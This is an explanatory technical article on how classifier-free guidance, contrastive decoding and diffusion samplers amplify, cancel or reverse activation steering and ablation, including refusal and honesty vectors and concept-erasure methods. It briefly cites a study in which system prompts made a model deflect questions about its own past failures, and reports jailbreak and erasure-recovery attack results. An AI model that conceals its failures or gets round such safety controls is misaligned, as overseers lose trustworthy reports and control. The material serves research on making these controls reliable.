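# How guidance, contrastive decoding, reranking, ensembling and voting change the effect of activation steering and ablation

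## Activation interventions and the sampling procedure around them

Activation steering and ablation change a neural network's behavior without retraining it. Both alter the numbers passing through a chosen point in the network as it runs. Researchers have used them, for instance, to make language models refuse more requests or answer more honestly, and to control whether an object appears in a generated image.

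Users rarely receive the network's own prediction. Software around the network may run it several times and combine the results, generate a dozen answers and keep one, or reuse computation from an earlier request. These steps can strengthen, weaken, reverse or cancel the effect of an intervention that works on the network alone.

### Activations and the two interventions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. The last vector in that stream decodes into the prediction for the next token, as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023)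 describes. That prediction consists of one unnormalised score, a logit, for every token the model knows. Exponentiating the logits $s$ and dividing by their total gives probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y')}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as likely.

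An activation intervention is any change to a model's activations at run time. Steering adds a fixed direction, the steering vector $v$, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the associated behaviour more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. To find $v$, most people start from a difference of means: collect activations on examples that show the behaviour, collect them on examples that don't, and subtract one average from the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used matched pairs. They took multiple-choice questions and appended to each either the answer letter $c^+$ that shows the behaviour or the letter $c^-$ that shows its opposite. They then averaged the difference between the activations $a$ at that letter, in one layer, over all $N$ questions $q_i$:

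$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(q_i, c_i^+) - a(q_i, c_i^-)\right]$$

Because the question text is identical within a pair, the subtraction removes most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. The vector $v$ was then added at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a strength of +1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts correction by the developers) from 0.57 to 0.83, and −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, a strength of +1 lowered the average probability from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

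Ablation removes something from the activations: a direction, a learned feature or a whole component. For a direction $r$ of length one, the formula in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent refusal, is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

The product $x \cdot r$ measures how much of the direction the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount, leaving none. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, call this operation vector rejection. Steering adds the same vector whatever the input is, whereas ablation changes the activation in proportion to how strongly the direction is present, and not at all where it is absent. This difference becomes important when several runs of the network are involved.

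### Why developers use them for safety

Steering is attractive mostly for practical reasons, since it takes almost no extra compute and an operator can switch it on or off for a single request. It also acts on misbehaviour whatever its origin. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, argue that a filter on incoming prompts can't catch a model whose fine-tuning has gone wrong, but a correction to the activations might. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to deflect questions about its own past failures. Steering at the best layers raised its honesty to between 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale, as scored by another language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar case for subtracting "persona vectors", directions for personality traits, when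 fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted trait. Steering can also be applied beyond text, and Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, used one method for both toxic language and the content of generated images.

How well steering controls a model is less settled. Wehner and colleagues gathered published comparisons and found that intervening on representations tended to beat prompting and fine-tuning. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found the opposite ranking when they gave the competing methods matched training data. On a standard jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals), preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, cut the attack's success rate from 0.411 to 0.027, while the best of three steering methods cut it to 0.308. The matched test deserves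 more weight, although further fine-tuning on harmless data raised the preference-trained model's rate back to 0.436. Shone and Dunlap (November 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reported that the output vectors of single neurons, with no extra training, steer models about as well as trained methods do.

### Where the sampling procedure starts

The sampling procedure is everything done to turn a model's raw predictions into the output a user receives. In a language model, the raw predictions are the logits. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps, and its raw predictions are the network's estimates of how the noisy image should change at each step. A pass is one run of the network whose prediction the procedure combines with those from other runs.

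*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a long survey covering only language models, groups sampling procedures by whether they work on single tokens, on whole sequences or on speed. For someone who has intervened on the activations, it is more useful to group them slightly differently, by what each procedure does with the change.

Some sampling procedures add up several weighted predictions before choosing an output. Image-model guidance, contrastive decoding and ensembles that average the predictions of several models all work this way. If steering or ablation changes one of the predictions, that change is multiplied by the prediction's weight in the sum, and this scaling is simple enough to calculate in advance.

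Reranking and voting choose among finished outputs. A reranker scores several candidate answers and returns the highest-scoring one, while a voting scheme returns the most common answer. Neither method has weights to add. Steering changes how often each kind of candidate appears, but the final answer also depends on the scores or the vote count, so a large shift in the candidates may not change the final answer, while a small shift may.

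The remaining methods check or reuse earlier computation. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Prompt caching stores the activations for a piece of text so that the next request doesn't have to recompute them. With either method, the intervention may be applied to a computation that doesn't determine the output.

### The weighted-sum rule

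Take the machinery that adds. Suppose a procedure runs $n$ passes with predictions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and combines them with fixed weights, some of which may be negative:

$$y = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

An intervention changes the prediction of pass $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i + d_i$. Put the new predictions into the sum, subtract the old sum, and only the changes remain:

$$\Delta y = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

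If every pass changes by the same amount $d$, this becomes $\Delta y = (\sum_i w_i)\,d$. The factor in front of the change, which we call the net multiplier, is then the sum of the weights. The change keeps its full strength if the weights sum to one and cancels if they sum to zero. If only pass $k$ changes, then $\Delta y = w_k d_k$ and the net multiplier is $w_k$, so a negative weight turns a push towards a behaviour into a push away from it.

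The results can differ widely, as two procedures show. Classifier-free guidance runs an image model with and without the prompt, then extrapolates from the unprompted prediction towards the prompted one by a scale $w$. The result is $w$ times the prompted (conditional) prediction plus $1-w$ times the unprompted one. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* that these two factors have opposite signs whenever $w$ exceeds one. Log-ratio decoding, the core of contrastive decoding, scores each token by its log-probability in one pass minus its log-probability in another. (Log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant that is the same for every token, so the same rule applies.) The table is derived from the formulas alone.

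| Procedure | Weights | Change $d$ in both passes | Change $d$ in first pass only | Change $d$ in second pass only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 and 0.5 | $d$ | $0.5d$ | $0.5d$ |
| Guidance, $w=5$ (first pass prompted) | 5 and −4 | $d$ | $5d$ | $-4d$ |
| Log-ratio | 1 and −1 | 0 | $d$ | $-d$ |

The column for equal changes is an idealisation. Each $d_i$ is the change in a prediction after the rest of the network has processed the altered activations, and two passes that read different text will respond a little differently to the same steering vector. Write $d_1 = d_2 + e$, where $e$ is the discrepancy. Guidance then gives $\Delta y = d_2 + we$, which leaves the shared change unscaled and multiplies the discrepancy by $w$. The log-ratio leaves only the discrepancy, $\Delta y = e$. Discrepancies are likely to be larger with ablation, since it removes only what each pass contains,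 and with conditional steering. Two of the methods that Herbster and colleagues tested alter a token's activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold, which could easily happen in one pass but not the other.

Even a single pass has a net multiplier. Many procedures divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$, which multiplies the intervention's effect on the logits by $1/\tau$. This also multiplies every other gap between logits by $1/\tau$, so at $\tau = 0.5$ both the intervention's effect and the gaps it has to overcome double. A multiplier above one therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger effect on behaviour.

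The rule is exact for the combined prediction at one step, given the same inputs with and without the intervention, but only approximate for the finished output. To choose a token, the procedure exponentiates the logits, may discard unlikely tokens, and picks one. Any of these operations can erase a small change or turn it into a different token. That token then becomes input to every later pass, so after twenty tokens the steered and unsteered runs may have quite different texts as input, which changes the $f_i$ themselves. Diffusion models have the same feedback, because each combined prediction determines the noisy image that the next step starts from.

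When a known multiplier lets only a fifth of the change through, making $\alpha$ five times larger may not restore the full effect, because the multiplier acts on the prediction while $\alpha$ acts on activations several layers earlier, with a non-linear network in between. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths, so a larger $\alpha$ can produce a different behaviour. There is also limited room to increase $\alpha$ before general performance suffers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched across four models and seven behaviours for the most effective strengths that kept the loss on three general benchmarks within a budget, then retested them on fresh questions. Only 37.5% of the non-zero settings still shifted the behaviour and stayed within a budget of one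 percentage point, compared with 72.7% for a budget of three points.

### Silent cancellation

Silent cancellation occurs when an intervention shifts the activations as intended but barely changes the final output, and nothing reports a fault. Suppose a model's next token is either "Sure", which begins a compliant answer, or "Sorry", which begins a refusal, and the sampling procedure subtracts the logits of pass B from those of pass A. A steering vector applied in both passes adds 4.0 to the logit for "Sorry" in pass A and 3.9 in pass B, so the subtraction leaves an increase of only 0.1.

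| | Logit, "Sure" | Logit, "Sorry" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass A, unsteered | 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Pass A, steered | 3.0 | 5.0 | 88% |
| Pass B, unsteered | 1.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Pass B, steered | 1.0 | 4.4 | 97% |
| A minus B, unsteered | 2.0 | 0.5 | 18% |
| A minus B, steered | 2.0 | 0.6 | 20% |

The user sees refusals rise only from 18% to 20%, even though testing either pass alone would suggest that the control works very well. Of the 4.0 that steering added to pass A, 0.1 remains, a net multiplier of 0.025. The code runs as written, so it logs no error.

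A vector that was feeble from the start can produce the same output. Let it add 0.1 to "Sorry" in pass A and nothing in pass B: the combined logits are again 2.0 and 0.6, and refusals again reach 20%. What separates the two faults is pass A on its own, where the strong vector gives 88% and the feeble one 13%. They also call for different repairs. A feeble vector needs more strength or a better direction. Under cancellation more strength is close to useless, since doubling both changes, to 8.0 and 7.8, lifts refusals only to 21%; the repair is to change which passes the intervention touches. (Later layers of the network may also undo a shift before it reaches the logits. Then pass A hardly moves either, and the sampling procedure is not to blame.)

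In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, lowered the jailbreak's average success rate across three models only from 0.411 to 0.407. The steering vector was probably too weak, because a more elaborate steering method lowered the rate to 0.308 in the same evaluation, which shows that the steps between activations and output could transmit a steering effect. Only examining the steered logits would settle the question.

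## Steering vectors under classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance makes an image model follow its prompt more closely, and many text-to-image systems let users adjust it with a setting called the guidance scale. Researchers have measured what happens to a steering vector more directly under this sampling procedure than under any other. Guidance takes a weighted sum of the outputs of two passes through the model, and one of the weights is negative, so a vector that improves images when applied in one pass can spoil them when applied in the other.

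### Two passes at every step

An earlier technique, classifier guidance, pushed each image towards a label with the help of a separate classifier, which someone first had to train on noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, did away with the classifier. While training a diffusion model they blanked out the label at random, so that a single network learned to remove noise both with a label and without one. Text-to-image models do the same with prompts. At each sampling step, guidance works like this:

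1. Run the network on the noisy image with the prompt. This is the conditional pass, and its prediction is $v_c$.
2. Run the network on the same noisy image with an empty prompt. This is the unconditional pass, and its prediction is $v_\varnothing$.
3. Extrapolate from $v_\varnothing$ towards $v_c$ by the guidance scale $w$.
4. Remove a little noise according to the result.

The extrapolation is

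$$v = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing)$$

The difference $v_c - v_\varnothing$ estimates how the image would have to change to fit the prompt better. If both predictions were exact, it would point in the direction in which an ideal classifier's confidence in the prompt rises fastest. For real networks, Ho and Salimans caution, it need not match the gradient of any classifier. A scale of 1 returns plain $v_c$. Larger scales exaggerate the difference, which makes images fit the prompt better and vary less. (Ho and Salimans count the scale from zero, so their 3.5 is $w = 4.5$ here.)

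A network may predict the noise in the image, the clean image, or a "velocity" that leads from one to the other. Simple formulas convert between these predictions, and the guided result is the same for all three because the weights $w$ and $1-w$ sum to one.

### What guidance does to a change

Suppose an intervention changes the conditional prediction by $\Delta_c$ and the unconditional one by $\Delta_\varnothing$. By the weighted-sum rule, the guided prediction changes by

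$$\Delta v = w\,\Delta_c + (1-w)\,\Delta_\varnothing$$

At $w = 4.5$, a vector that pushes flowers towards red pushes 4.5 times as hard if it is applied only in the conditional pass. If it is applied only in the unconditional pass, it pushes them away from red 3.5 times as hard.

Equal changes in both passes would keep their original strength, but real passes respond unequally. Let the unconditional change point the same way as the conditional change but be $\rho$ times as large. The net multiplier, measured against the conditional change, is then $w - (w-1)\rho$:

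| Guidance scale $w$ | $\rho = 0$ (conditional only) | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 1.2$ | Value of $\rho$ that cancels the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.50 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.13 |

Silent cancellation can happen under guidance too. At a scale of 7, a vector that moves the unconditional prediction 17% further than the conditional one has no effect on the guided prediction, and if the gap is larger, the vector moves the guided prediction in the opposite direction. Such a gap could easily arise because many networks rescale their activations between layers. Rescaling makes a vector's effect depend on its size relative to the activations, so the same vector has a larger effect on the pass with smaller activations.

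The directions of the two changes also matter. If the changes are equally long but about 26 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.9), the guided change at $w = 4.5$ is about twice as long as either, and part of it points in a direction that neither pass would produce alone. All these figures follow from the formula, but experiments are needed to determine how much a finished image changes.

### Separate vectors for each pass

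Meral and colleagues ran that experiment for a different purpose, to find out how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs) a constant shift in the activations could reproduce. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image model with public weights, and public versions of it that reinforcement learning had improved. One version was trained to write requested words legibly. Its reward, OCR, comes from software that reads the text in the image and compares it with the request. Another was trained to score well on PickScore, a model of human preferences between images.

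The team froze the original model and added steering vectors to the outputs of its blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. Each vector applied to one block, one pass, one half of the sampling steps, and either the image or text tokens. The vectors were the same for every prompt and random seed. There were 188 vectors, containing 288,768 numbers in total.

To fit the vectors, they added noise to finished images from an improved model, then adjusted the vectors until the steered original model predicted nearly the same velocity as the improved one. They fitted the conditional and unconditional passes separately, without using the guidance weights. The unconditional pass needs vectors too because reinforcement learning changes the network's weights, and the same weights process the empty prompt. Matching the improved model therefore requires reproducing the shift in both passes.

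They then generated images at $w = 4.5$, either with the full set of vectors or with the vectors of one pass left out. The gains below are relative to the unsteered original on the same prompts (1,018 for OCR and 2,048 for PickScore) and starting noise.

| Model | Weights on the changes | OCR gain | PickScore gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors | 4.5 and −3.5 | +0.325 | +1.416 |
| Conditional vectors only | 4.5 | +0.344 | +1.500 |
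| Unconditional vectors only | −3.5 | −0.046 | −1.335 |
| Model improved by reinforcement learning | 4.5 and −3.5 | +0.344 | +1.560 |

The effects have the signs the formula predicts. Vectors fitted to imitate a better model made images worse when added only to the unconditional pass, which has a negative weight. Leaving out these vectors and keeping the conditional ones raised both rewards slightly. According to Meral and colleagues, the vectors for the two passes point in similar directions and partly cancel in the subtraction, so removing the unconditional ones enlarges the net change, much as a larger steering strength would.

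The sizes of these effects are harder to interpret. If the rewards changed in proportion to the multipliers, the PickScore changes from the two sets of vectors applied separately would add up to the change from applying both. They add up to +0.165, but applying both raised PickScore by 1.416. The unconditional vectors lowered it by 1.335 points on their own, but by only 0.084 when added to the conditional vectors. PickScore probably levels off near the improved model's gain, so overshooting in the right direction changes it little, while steering in the wrong direction can lower it a lot.

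The loss may also come partly from general damage, since any large disturbance can spoil an image. Replacing the fitted vectors with random ones of the same length lowered PickScore by 4.704, so the drop of 1.335 may combine a reversed push with such damage. Flipping the sign of the unconditional vectors could separate the two, because a reversed push would then become a gain, while damage would still be a loss. The OCR score had less room to fall, since the unsteered model wrote the requested text exactly right in only 21.4% of cases.

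A higher guidance scale alone doesn't account for the improvements. Without steering, raising it from 4.5 to 6 changed PickScore by 0.00 and OCR by +0.032, and raising it to 7.5 changed them by −0.05 and +0.040.

Both rewards measure image quality, not safety. A vector meant to keep violence out of images would pass through the same two weights, but a PickScore gain doesn't measure how many violent images would remain.

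### One vector for both passes, and other guidance scales

In practice, most people have one vector and add it wherever the chosen layer runs. Meral and colleagues tested this too, by fitting a single set of vectors for both passes. When the vectors were the same for early and late steps, the shared set gained 1.30 points on PickScore and separate sets for each pass gained 1.46. The extra parameters don't explain the difference, because a shared set with different vectors for early and late steps had the same number of parameters as the separate sets and gained only 1.33.

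A compromise vector may work poorly because guidance amplifies its errors. Suppose the ideal changes in the two passes differ by a gap $g$, and the shared vector produces a change halfway between them. That change is too small for one pass and too large for the other, by $g/2$ each. Because guidance subtracts the unconditional pass, these opposite errors add up. At $w = 4.5$, the guided prediction is off by $2.25g + 1.75g = 4g$, even though the error in each pass is only $g/2$.

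Still, a shared vector, which keeps a net multiplier near one, gained 1.30 of the 1.61 points that the improved model gained in this comparison. Sharing caused a greater loss for vectors that were not fitted to the predictions. Simple averages of the difference in activations, which are closer to how most steering vectors are made, gained 0.62 when shared and 0.99 when separate, with the sampling steps divided into eight parts in both cases.

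The vectors also worked at guidance scales other than the 4.5 used to fit them. The team tested scales of 3, 6 and 7, and 20 and 28 sampling steps instead of 40, on 128 prompts per reward. The PickScore vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the improved model's gain, and the OCR vectors recovered 85% to 101%.

That result shows only that the vectors still imitate the improved model well at each guidance setting tested. Every comparison was with the improved model at the same setting, and guidance weighted that model's two changes in the same way as the vectors. The test also used vectors in both passes, so it doesn't establish the same robustness for a vector used only in the conditional pass. Such a vector has a net multiplier of $w$, which more than doubles when $w$ rises from 3 to 7.

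### Which pass to steer

Writing out the two obvious choices shows what each one does as the scale rises. Let $d$ be the change that the vector makes to a prediction, and assume for simplicity that it is the same in both passes. With the vector in the conditional pass only, the guided prediction is

$$v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing + d)$$

With the vector in both passes, it is

$$v_\varnothing + d + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing)$$

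In the first formula, $w$ multiplies the steering and the prompt's effect equally, so their ratio stays fixed. In the second, $w$ multiplies only the prompt's effect. This matters for safety controls, which usually have to oppose the prompt. If a user requests something that the vector should suppress and raises the scale from 4.5 to 9, the prompt's effect doubles. The effect of a vector applied in both passes stays the same, so its strength relative to the prompt halves.

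By this reasoning, the conditional pass is the better place for a control that has to work against the prompt. However, the control's strength then depends on the guidance scale, which users can often change. A vector tuned at a low scale could produce visible faults at a high one because its absolute effect grows with the scale.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, added the steering vector only to the text-conditioned pass. They wanted to stop Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older image model, from defaulting to one gender, age group or race when the prompt leaves these open. They generated images from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled the results, and trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the activations in each layer. They used the weights of the best classifiers as steering directions. For each batch of images,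 they picked a direction at random, giving each group an equal chance.

Bias here is the distance between the mix of people in the images and a reference mix, where zero is a perfect match. Steering cut it from 0.564 to 0.087 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.133 for age and from 0.558 to 0.266 for race, and image quality barely changed. A competing method based on learned features got closer to the reference on gender and age (0.046 and 0.049) but did worse on race (0.401). These results come from the full pipeline with guidance on, so they show that steering only the conditional pass can work well. The main experiments varied the layers but not the pass, so they don't show how steering both passes would compare.

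Steering only one pass takes some care because image software commonly stacks the conditional and unconditional inputs into one batch and runs them through the network together. Code that adds a vector to a layer's output then changes both, unless the programmer selects one half of the batch. Selecting the wrong half would put the vector in the unconditional pass alone, which was the worst case in the experiment by Meral and colleagues, and the program would still run without an error.

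### Amplifying on purpose

The same extrapolation can strengthen steering deliberately. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, worked mostly with models that take no prompt at all. They wanted to make such a model produce a chosen class of image, such as hamsters, from labelled examples alone. At each step in the later part of sampling, their method runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once untouched and once with a steering vector. Each run gives an estimate of the clean image. The sampler then extrapolates from the unsteered estimate to the steered one by a scale $s$:

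$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}_{\text{base}} + s\,(\hat{x}_{\text{steered}} - \hat{x}_{\text{base}})$$

When steering replaces the prompt in the guidance formula, the steered estimate has weight $s$ and the unsteered estimate has weight $1-s$. Only the steered estimate contains the change from steering, so guidance multiplies that change by exactly $s$. At $s = 1$, the sampler uses the steered estimate as it is.

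Extrapolation enlarges the effect of steering on the network's output without enlarging the disturbance inside the network. Increasing the steering strength isn't equivalent, because the remaining layers don't respond in proportion to the size of the disturbance. Unlike a larger steering strength, extrapolation requires one more run of the network at every step where the steering is active.

With the full method, a separate classifier recognised the intended class in 96.6% of images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 77.1% for the best competing method that needed no extra training. On four classes from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the figures were 75.8% and 59.8%. Part of this accuracy comes from a correction at high noise levels that doesn't change the activations, although activation steering alone reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10. Wang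 and colleagues report that amplification further improved the steering, but these comparisons don't isolate its contribution.

The method also raised the ratio of foreground to background sharpness from 2.25 to 2.58 when applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text prompt, to blur the background as a camera lens does. The two kinds of extrapolation multiply when combined. If a developer amplifies the steering in the conditional pass by $s = 2$ and then applies guidance at $w = 7$, the net multiplier is 14.

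### Ablation under guidance

Ablation is likely to differ more between the passes than steering does. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) is a useful case because its purpose is to keep unwanted content out of images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and selects features that respond to one concept, such as horses, and hardly to anything else. During image generation, the method checks whether such a feature is more active than its average. If so, it multiplies the feature by a negative number, which reverses the feature's contribution instead of just removing it.

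Cywiński and Deja trained the autoencoders only on activations from the conditional pass, at a guidance scale of 9, but the autoencoders process both passes during image generation. Ablation can therefore act in either pass, wherever a horse feature exceeds its threshold.

These features also activate in the unconditional pass, even though its prompt is empty. Both passes receive the same noisy image, so once that image begins to show a horse, the unconditional pass can represent the horse too. The two researchers in effect tested this by trying to identify the object from the features in the unconditional pass alone. An average of about two selected features per object gave high accuracy at most steps.

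We can infer from this how guidance should change the ablation's effect, although nobody has measured it. At a guidance scale of 9, the conditional prediction has a weight of 9 and the unconditional prediction a weight of −8. In the first steps, the noisy image holds little trace of a horse, so the features should respond mainly in the conditional pass, where the prompt names the animal, and guidance multiplies the ablation's effect by 9. If the early ablation fails to prevent the horse, a half-formed horse appears in both passes, the method ablates the features in both, and the net multiplier drops towards one. If the ablation changed the unconditional prediction by over an eighth more than the conditional one, the guided prediction would move back towards the horse.

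The final images show that the ablation's effects in the two passes did not cancel out completely. When a prompt asked for a removed painting style, a classifier failed to recognise that style in 96.76% of the images. For removed objects, the figure was 84.23%. The multipliers needed for objects ranged from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats. Unequal responses in the two passes could explain some of this range, as could feature quality. Running the ablation in one pass at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

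*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach causes severe visual faults when the negative multiplier is strong and leaves the concept partly in place when it is weak. The paper attributes the faults to activations unlike any that the model normally produces. Its alternative method uses the autoencoder only to locate the concept, then overwrites the affected patches with activations from elsewhere in the same image. This method scored up to 95.33% on a benchmark average that combines successful removal with preservation of everything else. Guidance may worsen the faults, because if an ablation distorts the conditional prediction and its threshold leaves the unconditional one unchanged, the sampler multiplies the distortion by $w$. This is a conjecture, but the replacement method should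 be less affected, since its activations stay within the normal range.

Ablating a concept can also cancel the effect of a negative prompt. In many image programs, users can name something they don't want, and the program substitutes that text for the empty prompt, so guidance pushes the image away from it. Suppose the prompt is "a farm at dawn", the negative prompt is "horse", and the tendency towards a horse is 0.2 in the conditional prediction and 1.0 in the negative-prompt prediction. At $w = 4.5$ the guided tendency is $4.5 \times 0.2 - 3.5 \times 1.0 = -2.6$, which pushes the image away from horses. Ablating the concept completely in both passes makes both tendencies zero, so the guided tendency is zero too. A horse is now more likely than before the ablation, because the negative prompt relied on the signal that was removed. These numbers are invented and real predictions are less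 tidy, but a developer who offers both features should test them together.

### Avoiding a concept or removing it

Some erasure methods change how the prompt guides the image, so the model may still be able to generate the concept even if prompting for it no longer works. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call this guidance-based avoidance and distinguish it from destruction-based removal, in which the model loses the concept. They compared seven methods that alter a model's weights, on ten objects and three art styles.

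Avoidance methods tended to leave the concept recoverable by means other than naming it. Destructive methods resisted recovery better but did more harm to unrelated concepts. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of images after the most direct destructive method, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, compared with 75.0% after a method that edits the layers where text enters. Lu and colleagues stress that the division isn't absolute, since some methods looked destructive in one test and like avoidance in another.

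In the extreme case of avoidance, erasure makes the prediction for "horse" identical to the prediction for an empty prompt. Then $v_c - v_\varnothing$ is zero, so the guided prediction is $v_\varnothing$ at every guidance scale and the model generates an unprompted image. Two of the avoiding methods in the comparison came close to this, moving their outputs towards unprompted images, which were more varied than the substitutes that destructive methods produced.

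A steering vector or ablation applied only in the conditional pass makes the model avoid a concept without removing it, because the unconditional prediction and the weights are unchanged. Ablation in both passes goes further and can block a concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. When Cywiński and Deja attacked their method with prompts optimised to bring back a removed style, its success rate barely fell. The rate fell much more for objects, but mostly because the classifier assigned labels arbitrarily to images with no clear object in them. Measured similarity to the removed object rose only from 0.233 to 0.240. Ablation in both passes still doesn't delete anything from the model, and the concept returns when the ablation is switched off.

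### Models that guide in a single pass

Running two passes per step takes a lot of compute, so some developers train a guidance-distilled model, which produces the guided prediction directly. FLUX.1-dev, a widely used image model, is guidance-distilled. It runs a single pass per step and takes the guidance scale as an input.

A guidance-distilled model has no separate unconditional pass to subtract, so developers don't have to choose which pass to steer, and the multiplier outside the network is 1 at any guidance scale. But the network now exaggerates the prompt's effect internally, and a steering vector may enter before, after or in the middle of where this happens. The guidance formula can't be used to predict how the vector's effect will vary with the scale, so developers have to measure it. A team that replaces a two-pass model with its distilled version should also expect its old steering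 settings to be wrong. For example, if the vector acted only in the conditional pass at a scale of 3.5, guidance multiplied its effect by 3.5, and the distilled model no longer applies that multiplier.

Steering still works in these models. On FLUX.1-dev, Meral and colleagues fitted one vector per slot without distinguishing between passes. The vectors recovered 90.0% of the PickScore gain from reinforcement learning and 96.3% of the gain on another preference score. Because they were fitted to this model from scratch, the result is little evidence of whether a vector or a strength from a two-pass model would carry over.

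### Guidance on a language model's logits

The same extrapolation works on logits. A developer can run a language model with and without an instruction, then amplify the difference between the two sets of logits so that the text follows the instruction more closely. The experiments above all concern images and video, so the analysis below is derived from the formula.

In the earlier worked example, the refusal vector raised the logit for "Sorry" by 4.0 in one pass and by 3.9 in the other. If the first pass is the one with the instruction and $w = 1.5$, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and the guided logit rises by $1.5 \times 4.0 - 0.5 \times 3.9 = 4.05$. Guidance preserves the vector's effect almost exactly, whereas plain subtraction of the two passes reduced it to 0.1. Adding the vector only in the instructed pass would raise the logit by 6.0. Adding it only in the other pass would lower the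 logit by 1.95, so the refusal vector would make refusals rarer.

By default the vector would probably enter both passes, since both process the same generated tokens. Steering that switches on only past a threshold is less predictable. If the harmful request appears in the input to only one pass, the vector may at first act only in that pass. It may then start acting in the other pass as the answer turns harmful, which would move the multiplier from 1.5 towards 1 mid-reply.

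## A diffusion sampler and an attention layer that absorb a shift

Under guidance, a shift can cancel because two passes enter the result with opposite signs. A shift can also cancel with a single pass if the sampler uses that pass's prediction twice. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a common sampler for image models, does this at every step, and in 2023 three researchers argued that a shift in the network's prediction therefore can't change the image. Their algebra holds for one step, but each step leaves a small remainder, and these add up over a full run. Some attention layers do cancel a shift exactly, however strong it is.

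### One prediction used twice

A noisy image $x_t$ is a mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and random noise $n$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

The cumulative signal level $a_t$ is close to 0 when sampling starts from almost pure noise, and it reaches 1 when the image is finished. (The step number $t$ counts down.) At each step the network predicts the noise, $\epsilon$. DDIM solves the equation above for $x_0$ to get an estimate of the clean image, then puts back slightly less noise than before:

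$$x_{t-1} = \underbrace{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}}_{\text{clean-image term}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon}_{\text{noise term}}$$

The noise prediction $\epsilon$ has a minus sign in the clean-image term and a plus sign in the noise term, so an intervention that changes it to $\epsilon + \delta$ moves the two terms in opposite directions. In a step from a signal level of 0.50 to 0.52, $\delta$ is multiplied by $-\sqrt{0.52} \approx -0.721$ in the clean-image term and by $+\sqrt{0.48} \approx +0.693$ in the noise term. By the weighted-sum rule, the net multiplier is the sum of these, about −0.028, so only 4% of the change to the clean-image term remains.

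Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, stated this as a theorem. They wrote the remainder in terms of the step size $\beta_t = 1 - a_t/a_{t-1}$:

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{1-a_t-\beta_t} - \sqrt{1-a_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\;\delta$$

The fraction shrinks to zero as $\beta_t$ does. Kwon and colleagues call the change negligible because the steps are small, and they give 0.001 as an example of the largest $\beta_t$. At $\beta_t = 0.001$ and $a_t = 0.5$, the remainder is about −0.0007.

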